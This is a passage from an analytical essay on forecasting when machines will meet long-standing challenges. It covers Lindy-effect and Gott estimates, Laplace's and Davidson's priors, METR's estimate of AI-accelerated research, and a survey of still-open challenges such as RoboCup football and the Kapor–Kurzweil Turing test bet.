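The wider record of 2026 is harder to reconcile with those rates. At 1% a year, about one of Hisano and Sornette's 84 open conjectures would be settled each year. Between May and September, according to Yang-Hui He's list, AI systems settled the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and questions about infinite groups and the six-dimensional sphere, as well as Navier–Stokes. He picked these examples because they had been solved, so they don't give a rate, but they suggest the old rate no longer holds.

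On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Yang-Hui He reports general agreement that they range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, to claims that are wrong. OpenAI had not formalised all of them in Lean or checked them all. Until somebody does, the 372 problems can't count as solved in a survival curve.

### Age or attention?

AI solved the oldest problem in Epoch's test, so age alone did not put a problem out of its reach. But age is a poor measure of difficulty, because some problems have gone decades without a serious attempt. In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that he knew ten people who would appreciate a solution.

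A made-up example shows why attention matters. Half of all problems are easy, and each serious attempt at one has a 20% chance of success. The other half are hard, and the chance is 1%. The first attempt at a problem then has a 10.5% chance of success. After 20 failed attempts, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the next attempt has a 1.3% chance. The problem's age plays no part in this calculation, but it will still seem to matter in any list where older problems have received more attempts, as they probably have on Wikipedia's list of famous conjectures. Attention is then a *confounder*, a hidden cause that makes age look important.

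The order of events in 2026 fits this explanation, at least at first. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. But he also names three much-studied problems that AI solved, including the unit distance problem. Little-studied problems therefore seem to have been solved first, but by summer AI no longer reliably failed at much-studied ones. People also chose which problems to give the machines, and hobbyists had good reason to start with the easy ones.

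Recent human progress may be a better guide than either. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, because mathematicians were getting close. OpenAI tried its system on all the open Millennium problems, but it moved agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved a related question about fluids, so the failures on the others are weak evidence of how hard those problems are.

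Epoch's results can't settle the question, because five solutions are too few and nearly all of Bloom's 68 conjectures are much studied. A better test would include old and recent problems, both famous and neglected, and give the same model the same budget for each. Researchers would record each problem's field, the year it was posed, the number of published attempts to solve it, and the date of the last partial result. They would have to search the old literature first, so that they don't count problems like number 333 as open. Counting published attempts would still miss mathematicians who failed and published nothing.

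At $300 per attempt, trying each of the 652 open Erdős problems once would cost about $196,000, less than Epoch spent on its attempts with Astra. Somebody would first have to write Lean statements for the problems that lack them. If 3% of attempts succeeded, as in Epoch's test, there would be about 20 solutions, enough to detect a large effect of age or attention but not a small one.

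## Does a challenge that has stood long have long left to stand?

People tend to expect a problem that has gone unsolved for decades to stay unsolved for decades more. In some classes of things, those that have lasted longer do tend to have longer left to last, which is called the *Lindy effect*. According to Ord, many insects, frogs and grasses show it. Most of them die young, so one that has survived for a while can expect to live longer from then on than a newborn can. Adult humans do not show it, because their remaining life expectancy falls every year. If AI challenges show the Lindy effect, the age of an open challenge is useful for forecasting when machines will meet it.

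### The broad and narrow forms

The name "Lindy effect" goes back to 1964, when Albert Goldman published an anecdote about Lindy's Deli and the careers of comedians. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned it into a rule. He wrote that however long a person's collected works are so far, they will on average continue for an equal additional amount. The essayist Nassim Taleb developed the idea in 2012. In his example, a book in print for 40 years can expect another 40, and if it lasts ten more, it can then expect another 50.

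In its broad form, the Lindy effect means only that expected remaining life grows with age, which is all Taleb officially claimed. In its narrow form, expected remaining life equals age. Eliazar showed in 2017 that if expected remaining life is always the same multiple of age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto curve, (t₀/t)^a, whose hazard falls with age.

The exponent *a* depends on whether the rule uses the mean or the median. If the mean further life always equals the age, *a* is 2. A 40-year-old book then has an even chance of going out of print within 17 years, and a few very long-lived books pull the mean up to 40 years. If the median further life always equals the age, *a* is 1 and the mean is infinite. The two versions contradict each other, although people often quote them as one rule.

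The median version is simpler to use. Under it, a challenge that has stood for t₀ years will still stand at age t with probability t₀/t. A 50-year-old challenge has a one-in-two chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. Ord uses the term "Lindy estimate" for the guess that something's remaining life will equal its current age.

### Gott's random moment

In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same estimate without any data on lifetimes. He started from the Copernican principle, that observers should not assume they are in a special position. Someone who comes across a Broadway play, for example, has probably not arrived on its first or last night. If the present is equally likely to be any moment of the play's run, there is a 95% chance that the play is between 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through. Its further life is 39 times its age at 2.5% and 1/39 of its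 age at 97.5%, so it has a 95% chance of lying between those limits. The present is also as likely to fall in the first half of the run as in the second, so the median further life equals the age.

Gott first used the method in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He assumed that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, rather than the middle 95%, and predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays were running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their 95% intervals. About 94% of the 313 world leaders then in power also left office within theirs. But these intervals are easy to hit because they are so wide. A play that has run for one year is predicted to run for between another nine days and another 39 years.

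Gott also gave a second argument, in which he assumed complete ignorance and so treated every order of magnitude of lifetime as equally likely. Accounting for the present age then leads again to t₀/t. Ord calls the argument remarkable but warns that it depends on knowing nothing else. Data on similar things would change the answer. John D. Cook likewise says on his mathematics blog that anyone with evidence that a technology is in decline has to account for it.

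### Why an unknown hazard is enough

A natural explanation for the Lindy effect is that old things have become tougher, as Taleb suggested. Ord shows that the effect can arise without anything getting tougher. Suppose that a challenge has the same hazard every year, but nobody knows what it is. If every value between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely, the chance that the challenge still stands at age t is the average over all the possible exponential curves:

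S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

When t is large, e^(−Kt) is almost zero, so the curve is close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever the age doubles. With a maximum hazard of 0.5 a year, a forecaster's best estimate of the hazard starts at 0.25. If the challenge still stands after ten years, the estimate is about 0.1, and after 50 years it is 0.02. The estimate drops because a challenge with a high hazard would probably have fallen by then, even though the challenge is as hard as it was on the first day.

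The same formula describes a mixed population in which each member has its own constant hazard, such as a list of easy and hard challenges. In Ord's example, a mixture of many kinds of radioactive atoms shows the Lindy effect, although an atom of any one kind is equally likely to decay at every age.

The Lindy effect can hold even if every challenge gets easier as it ages. If the hazard grows in proportion to a power of the age, such as the age itself or its square, the expected further life still increases with age, though more slowly. If the hazard instead grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage a year, the effect disappears. The table applies Ord's formulas to both cases, assuming that the scale of the hazard is unknown and could be anything from zero to a high maximum.

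| How the hazard changes with age | Median further life at age 20 | Median further life at age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 years | 50 years |
| Grows in proportion to age | 8 years | 21 years |
| Grows in proportion to age squared | 5 years | 13 years |
| Doubles every five years | 5 years | 5 years |

In the last row, the median further life is the time the hazard takes to double. This row matters most for AI because the money and computation behind AI research have grown by large percentages.

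The Lindy effect also requires that hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every challenge had a hazard of at least 0.05 a year, the median further life could never exceed 14 years, even for a challenge that had stood for a century.

### Calibrated but often far off

Ord also proves that the Lindy estimate is always calibrated, meaning that it is too high exactly as often as it is too low. This holds even for things that don't show the Lindy effect. Suppose everybody lived to exactly 80 and somebody guessed each person's remaining years once a year, always answering with the person's age. The guesses would be too low for people under 40 and too high for those over 40, so the errors would balance.

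The Lindy estimate, which guesses that a person will live as many more years as they already have, would be terrible even if it were too high as often as too low. It would give a 20-year-old 20 more years when the true figure is 60, and a 70-year-old 70 more when the true figure is ten. Anyone who knew the distribution of lifetimes could instead guess the median remaining life at each age. That guess is also too high as often as too low, and it has the smallest average error of any guess. The two agree at every age only if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

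The Lindy estimate was far off for Go. Coulom's forecast of "maybe ten years" appeared in May 2014, 49 years after Good's article. At that point the Lindy estimate was 49 more years, and Gott's interval ran from 1.3 to 1,911 years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 1.8 years after the forecast. The formula gave Go only a 3.5% chance of falling that soon (1 − 49 ÷ 50.8). The outcome was inside Gott's interval, but the interval was so wide that almost any outcome would have been. Coulom, who knew how well the programs played, was wrong by eight years, while the Lindy estimate was wrong by 47.

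The starting date affects this result. If we count from Deep Blue's win in 1997, the Go challenge had stood for only 17 years in May 2014, and the chance that a machine would meet it within 1.8 years was about 10%.

By 1987, chess had stood as a challenge for 37 years, counting from Shannon's paper. The Lindy estimate for a machine win was 2024, with an interval of 11 months to 1,443 years from 1987. It implied a 21% chance that a machine would win by 1997, when Deep Blue did. Levy correctly forecast 1997 from the progress of brute-force programs. Counting from the Fredkin Prize of 1980 instead moves the Lindy estimate to 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win.

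The estimate was not always too late. The next table shows what it would have been in other years, with chess counted from 1950 and Go from 1965.

| Game | Year of the estimate | Estimated fall | Actual fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1964 | 1997 | 33 years too early |
| Chess | 1973 | 1996 | 1997 | 1 year too early |
| Chess | 1987 | 2024 | 1997 | 27 years too late |
| Go | 1980 | 1995 | 2016 | 21 years too early |
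| Go | 1990 | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Go | 2014 | 2063 | 2016 | 47 years too late |

The Lindy estimate is nearly right around the middle of a challenge's life, but nobody knows when that is until the challenge has fallen. Its errors balance only if people are equally likely to ask how long a challenge has left at every age. In practice they ask more when machines start to do well. Coulom, for example, gave his interview after Crazy Stone had used a head start to beat a professional. If interest in a challenge doubles every three years until the challenge falls, about half the questions come in its last three years, and the estimate will usually be too long.

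Gott's test on Broadway avoided this problem by taking every play running on one day. A crude equivalent uses four well-known challenges open on 1 January 2010.

| Challenge | Age on 1 January 2010 | Further time it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Go | About 45 years | 6 years |
| Switchboard | About 18 years | 8 years |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | About 13 years | 7 years |
| RoboCup goal | About 13 years | Nearly 17 years so far |

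One of the four has outlasted its Lindy estimate. We would expect two, but the difference is well within chance. The sample also favours short times, since people mostly remember challenges that fell. But the three that fell did so within 17 months of each other, although the oldest was more than three times the age of the youngest.

### Whether old challenges are harder

The case for using age is that survival is evidence of difficulty. By 2014 programmers had been trying and failing for decades to write a program that could beat the best Go players. A forecaster should expect a challenge with that record to be harder than one from last year that nobody has attempted. Ord thinks the Lindy estimate may be the best possible when the forecaster knows only a challenge's age.

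But this argument is about failed attempts, and years are a reasonable substitute for them only if attempts come at a steady rate and are about equally good. An attempt at Go in 2015 had a much better chance than one in 1975, because it had far more computing power and better methods.

The case against using a challenge's age to predict how much longer it will stand is that money, computation and methods change over time and affect old and new challenges alike. If these improvements raise each challenge's hazard by 10.5% a year, the hazard doubles in about seven years. Ord's results then imply that an old challenge has a median of about seven years left, whether it has stood for 30 years or 60.

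Two effects are probably real: challenges differ enormously in difficulty, so the easy ones fall first, and machines improve over time. A challenge's age helps predict how much longer it will stand if the first effect is larger, but the current year is a better predictor than age if the second is. Neural networks met both Go and Switchboard after decades, though the two had little in common, which suggests that the year matters more.

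### Counting effort in place of years

If attempts are what matter, a forecaster can count them directly. In the early 19th century Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, n times, and gets white every time. Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the chance that the next ball is black as 1 ÷ (n + 2), if all mixtures were equally likely at the start.

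For Go in May 2014, each year without a fall counts as a white ball. After 49 of them, the chance of a fall is 1/51 in the next year and 3.8% within two years. The two-year figure is close to the Lindy estimate's 3.5% because Laplace's rule is the Lindy estimate in whole steps. Applying the rule to years therefore doesn't correct the Lindy estimate, but the rule works with any kind of trial.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human for no more money. By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the start of the field in 1956. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

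Davidson considered this far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. Counting each month as a trial would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research would have been different. He therefore replaced the rule with a more general formula:

E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

E(p) is the estimated chance of success on the next trial, 1/N is the estimate for the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. Failures reduce the estimate faster when v is smaller. Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. To choose N, Davidson listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects from other fields, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value, and called the evidence for these numbers weak.

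With N = 300, n = 64 and v = 1, the chance that the challenge is met in the next year is 1/364, and the chance that it is met by 2036 is about 4%. Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who expected a challenge to take centuries has little reason to change the forecast after it has stood for a few decades.

A more cautious first guess would have made the forecast for Go worse. Treating Go like Davidson's 11 projects, which had a median of 75 years, gives an N of 76. After 49 failures, the formula then gives a 1.6% chance of Go falling within two years, less than half the Lindy figure.

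Changing the definition of a trial helps. Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total years researchers have worked on AI, and in the computation used to build the largest systems. If a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, 4% growth in a year counts as about four trials, and 20% growth as about 18. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
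|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined the methods, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The range is wide mostly because of the first-trial chance, which is a matter of judgement.

Suppose the total work ever done on Go programs doubled between May 2014 and March 2016. A Lindy estimate based on work instead of years would then have given Go a 50% chance of falling in that period, rather than 3.5%. But nobody measured the total, and a forecaster in May 2014 would also have had to foresee DeepMind's project. Estimating from work requires predicting future effort, though growth in computing is easier to predict than breakthroughs.

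Davidson's framework also leaves out how close machines already are. For AGI in 2021, he thought this made the near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near the goal. For Go in 2014, it would have made the estimates too low, because programs already played as well as very strong amateurs.

### If computation has to pass a threshold

In the models so far, years of failure lower the estimated chance of success in the coming year or barely change it. In a model with a threshold, they can raise it. Suppose machines meet a challenge as soon as they have enough computation, but nobody knows how much is enough. Suppose also that the required amount is between 1 and 10^12 times what was available when the challenge was set, with each power of ten equally likely, and that computation grows tenfold every two years. Machines must then meet the challenge within 24 years.

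After ten years, computation has passed five of the 12 powers and the threshold is somewhere in the remaining seven. The median wait is seven years, and the chance that the challenge falls in the next year is 7%. After 20 years only two powers remain, so the median wait is two years and the chance for the next year is 25%. The Lindy estimates at those ages are ten and 20 years, so the two methods give different answers about whether an old challenge is closer to falling.

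A random walk gives the longest estimate. Ord describes a suggestion by Taleb that each thing has a robustness that drifts up and down at random, and that its life ends when its robustness hits a floor. The median remaining life is then three times the current age. This model would fit AI challenges if machines were as likely to get worse as better, but the computation behind them has mostly grown.

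Chess fits the threshold model fairly well, because programs kept one basic method and got stronger with faster hardware. Go fits it less well, because random play and then neural networks lowered the threshold. A forecaster who had calculated the threshold for the chess method would have predicted a date much too late. The upper end of the range is also a guess. If computation passes it and the challenge still stands, the forecaster learns only that the range was wrong. Davidson's formula cannot represent a definite end point, which he lists among its weaknesses.

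### If research itself is speeding up

Effort is harder to count if AI does some of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

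According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the figure lower, at 1.4 times, when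 the index includes models from all developers, and says that other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

Studies of individual workers are less clear. In February METR (2026) reported that experienced open-source programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The same group had been 19% slower in early 2025. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing to argue that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

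Faster research shortens any estimate based on age. If the past year contained two ordinary years of progress, a challenge set five years ago has survived six years of research. Its Lindy estimate is six more years of research, which will take three calendar years at the new speed. The table repeats this calculation for other speeds, assuming that the speed-up applies to both the whole field and the challenge itself. In the last row, research is already twice as fast as it was, and its speed doubles every year from now on.

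| Speed of research over the past year and from now on | Median further life at age 5 | Median further life at age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1.3 times | 4.1 years | 39 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 26 years |
| 3 times | 2.3 years | 17 years |
| 2 times, then doubling every year | 1.6 years | 4.2 years |

A single doubling of speed is small compared with the width of Gott's interval, which already runs from 1/39 to 39 times the challenge's age. If speed kept growing, the exponential hazard that removes the Lindy effect would return, and the 50-year-old challenge would stand for a median of about four more years.

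Some forecasters expect something close to this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. One version of their model assumes a factor of 1.2 in May, and a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means doubling about once a year. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and relied more on METR's report than on any other source.

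METR's index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, so the shorter times in the table are most plausible for mathematics and programming. Folding laundry also requires handling objects, and the evidence from Anthropic does not show that progress on robots has sped up. The first row of the table may still apply to such challenges.

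## Which declared challenges are still open, and how long have they stood?

The oldest challenge in the table below has stood for 29 years and the youngest for less than two. Each notable result shows that the challenge was still open on that date, so the age is correct only if no machine has met the challenge since.

| Challenge | Who set it, and when | Condition for success | Notable result | Age in December 2026, if still open |
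|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | RoboCup's organisers, 1997 | Humanoid robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050 | First eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots, July 2026 | 29 years |
| Long Turing test | Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes for human in two-hour interviews by the end of 2029 | GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of five-minute tests, 2025 | 24 years |
| Coffee test | Steve Wozniak, by 2010 | A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home | Robots tidied unfamiliar kitchens, 2025 | 16 years |
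| NetHack, a dungeon game | Facebook researchers, 2020 | A program finishes the game | No program finished it in a 2021 contest | 6 years |
| Driving anywhere | John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, 2022 | Cars that drive wherever a person could carry passengers in major cities by 2030 | Driverless taxis inside fixed areas, since 2020 | 4 years |
| Laundry | Second Thoughts, 2023 | A robot does the laundry in several unfamiliar homes | None under these conditions | 3 years |
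| Marcus–Brundage bet | Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Judges decide after 2027 | 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, January 2025 | None stated | 44.4%, February 2026 | Nearly 2 years |

### Football against the world champions

RoboCup is a yearly robot football contest. Its *Objective* sets the goal of beating the world champions with fully autonomous robots, in a match that follows the official FIFA rules.

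The best year to count from is 1997, when RoboCup held its first official games. The count could also start earlier. According to RoboCup's own history, the Canadian computer scientist Alan Mackworth wrote about football-playing robots in 1992, and a group in Japan announced the project in September 1993. A later possible start is 2002, when humanoid robots first competed. Depending on the starting year, the challenge is between 24 and 34 years old.

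The organisers justified the football challenge's 50-year deadline by comparison with earlier achievements. About 50 years passed between the first digital computers and Deep Blue, and they gave the same figure for the time between the Wright brothers' first aircraft and the Moon landing. That second gap was actually 66 years, from 1903 to 1969. Adding 66 years to 1997 would put the deadline in 2063.

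In July 2026 two full teams of humanoid robots played each other for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0 in Incheon, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). RoboCup called it a full match, but DFKI, the German research centre that helps run B-Human, reported in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) that it lasted only one half. The University of Texas team played three against three at the same tournament.

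Teams once had to build a robot that could walk and get up after a fall, but now they can buy one. Of the 59 humanoid teams in Incheon, 38 used machines from the Beijing company Booster Robotics, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). UT Austin's division grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Even so, UT Austin (2026) reported that its robots struggled to find the ball on a larger field than the one at home. At free kicks they tried to pass to a teammate when none was on the pitch, and their striker took so long to line up a shot that defenders could block it.

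The Next Web concluded that the hard problem is now the robots' brains rather than their bodies. Matches between robots are poor evidence for this, because a slow robot is at no disadvantage against an equally slow one. In June 2025 Booster's founder said that robots could reach about one metre a second and compared their football to that of five- and six-year-olds (Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*). Professional players can sprint at more than eight metres a second.

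At RoboCup 2025 a human team beat the winning humanoid team. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee who took part, said in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the robots were surprisingly fast. She also listed abilities that robots still need to bring to the humanoid league, such as responding to the referee's whistle and communicating with teammates and a coach.

The robots also play on much smaller pitches and for less time. DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports a field of 22 by 14 metres in Beijing in August 2026 and mentions matches of two ten-minute halves. A standard international match lasts 90 minutes on a pitch of 105 by 68 metres, which is 23 times as large.

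Recent experiments on single skills show a similar gap. KultureGeek's *Un humanoïde apprend à tirer et dribbler avec une caméra de profondeur* describes a humanoid that saw only through a depth camera. With no opponents on the field, it scored 26 of 38 shots in the easiest set-up and 33 of 60 in the hardest. Таралеж's *Робот срещу човека?* reports that another system, running on a Booster robot, succeeded with 80% to 90% of forward kicks. The two groups tested under different conditions, so the second robot is not necessarily better at shooting.

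Peter Stone, whose teams have won many RoboCup trophies, told ACM (2025) that he was not sure the 2050 goal is achievable, citing the large gap in agility between humanoid robots and professional players. He has also joked that the founders chose 2050 because most of them would have retired by then. Ubbo Visser, RoboCup's president, is more hopeful because robot bodies and AI have improved at the same time. The Lindy estimate, which uses only the challenge's age, gives the robots about a 45% chance of meeting the goal by 2050.

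Football has no scale that rates both people and machines, which chess had and which made Levy's forecast possible. RoboCup credits part of computer chess's success to ratings, which showed how strong each program was. It changes its own rules every year to encourage research, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Regular matches against human teams, starting with children, would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

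The world champions would also have to agree to play against robots, and The Next Web notes that hard-kicking robots have already injured bystanders at other events. The challenge could therefore stay open even after robots became good enough to win.

### Two hours of conversation instead of five minutes

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about 50 years a machine would do so well at his test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes of questioning. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand a chance in a contest with no limits on the questions.

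In 2014 the organisers of a contest declared that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. They had set the pass mark at 30%, based on Turing's forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, but he refused to claim victory, Business Insider reported in *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He expected many more dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

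In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a better experiment, in which students and paid online participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. Even then, they were right only 64% of the time, below Turing's limit of 70%.

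Turing's forecast had come true by 2025, about 25 years late, but his standard was low. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed for human in 23% of the same tests. It has no understanding of language, yet it fell only seven points short of the 30% that Turing's standard required.

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet is much stricter. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published, call for three judges, three human rivals and one computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

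1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitator could fail the second condition by bad luck. If the judges cannot tell the candidates apart, their rankings are random, and the computer can easily end up near the bottom, although ties count in its favour.

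The extra time matters more for letting a judge set traps, return to an earlier story, or teach the candidate a new game and see how it plays than for testing memory. Two people typing steadily for two hours produce perhaps 10,000 words, which fit easily in the context windows of current language models. The judges may also be harder to fool than students and online participants, because a committee that includes Kapor, Kurzweil or their representatives chooses them.

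Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) argues that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person to pass the Turing test. He doubted that a machine without a body or a life of its own could do that under close questioning. Kurzweil bases his prediction on the exponential growth of technology, though his date has moved. In 1990 he expected a machine to pass in about 2020, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

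In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. The Lindy estimate, based only on the bet's age, would give him about 11%. Forecasters were less confident about a separate question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. A copy of the page for Barnett's (2020) question about the bet shows May 2029 as their median date for that test. They apparently expect the bet's judges to be easier to fool than well-informed opponents.

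A machine could be able to meet this challenge years before it is officially met, because only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can settle it. Whoever calls for a session before 2029 has to find the money for it, and the foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one.

### Driving across a desert and driving anywhere

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley won the prize, by then $2 million, in just under seven hours.

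Vehicles completed the desert race 19 months after every team had failed, so a poor first result did not mean the challenge would last. The race was also a much narrower task than ordinary driving. DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates, the vehicles met no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and one successful run was enough.

In 2014 the engineering body SAE International published a scale of driving automation. At its top level, Level 5, a car can drive itself wherever and whenever a human driver could. In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood $10,000 that passengers in major cities would be able to use Level 5 cars by 1 January 2030. Waymo has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020, but only in areas it has chosen.

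Safety is harder to demonstrate than the ability to finish a course. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The constant-hazard formula applies, with miles in place of years. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to do this. A record from sunny city streets would also be weak evidence of safety in snow or on mountain roads.

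Second Thoughts contrasts the slow progress of self-driving cars with progress on artificial tests such as chess and the bar exam, which it says was often faster than expected. Chess is a weak example because it took machines 30 years longer than Simon and Newell had forecast. The bar exam is a better one because every candidate gets the same complete questions and a wrong answer hurts nobody.

### An exam without a pass mark

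Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Its makers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer. Most models at first scored below 10%, but the makers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, without tools, and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 44.4% is best read as a minimum for what machines could score in December 2026.

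Some of the official answers are probably wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, and chemists expect that in bulk it would be a solid and, unlike most noble gases, fairly reactive. The exam's makers checked again and estimated that about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health are disputed.

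Errors at that rate would limit even a perfect expert to 82%. Nobody knows the error rate for the whole exam. Nobody has measured how well people do on it either, since no individual could answer questions on both ancient inscriptions and quantum physics. A fair human baseline would need a panel of specialists, each answering other people's questions in their own field, much as in GPQA.

The exam has no pass mark, so nobody can say whether it is still open. Saturation is the most workable criterion, as it was for FrontierMath Tier 4, but the exam's answers need to be corrected first.

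### What the open challenges have in common

No single feature explains why all eight are still open.

| Challenge | Physical action? | Length of one attempt | How it is marked | Attempts at the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Yes | 90 minutes | Final score | None against professionals |
| Long Turing test | No | 24 hours of interviews | Three judges | Few opportunities before 2029 |
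| Coffee and laundry | Yes | Minutes to hours | An observer | No regular contest |
| Driving anywhere | Yes | Any journey | Safety record | Constant, but in limited areas |
| NetHack | No | Tens of thousands of moves | The game | One large contest and some later tests |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | No | Up to a whole book | A panel of judges | Judged once, after 2027 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | One question | A program | Nearly every leading model |

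Machines now win at some physical tasks, although physical action is the most obvious candidate for a challenge that is still open. The Next Web reports that humanoid robots have beaten a human half-marathon record, and AIhub reported in April 2026 that a Sony AI table tennis robot had beaten professional players. Researchers who answered Grace's survey in 2016 gave a machine an even chance of beating the best humans over five kilometres by 2026, and the 2022 panel moved the date to 2032, according to Alexander. The half-marathon result suggests that the earlier panel was closer.

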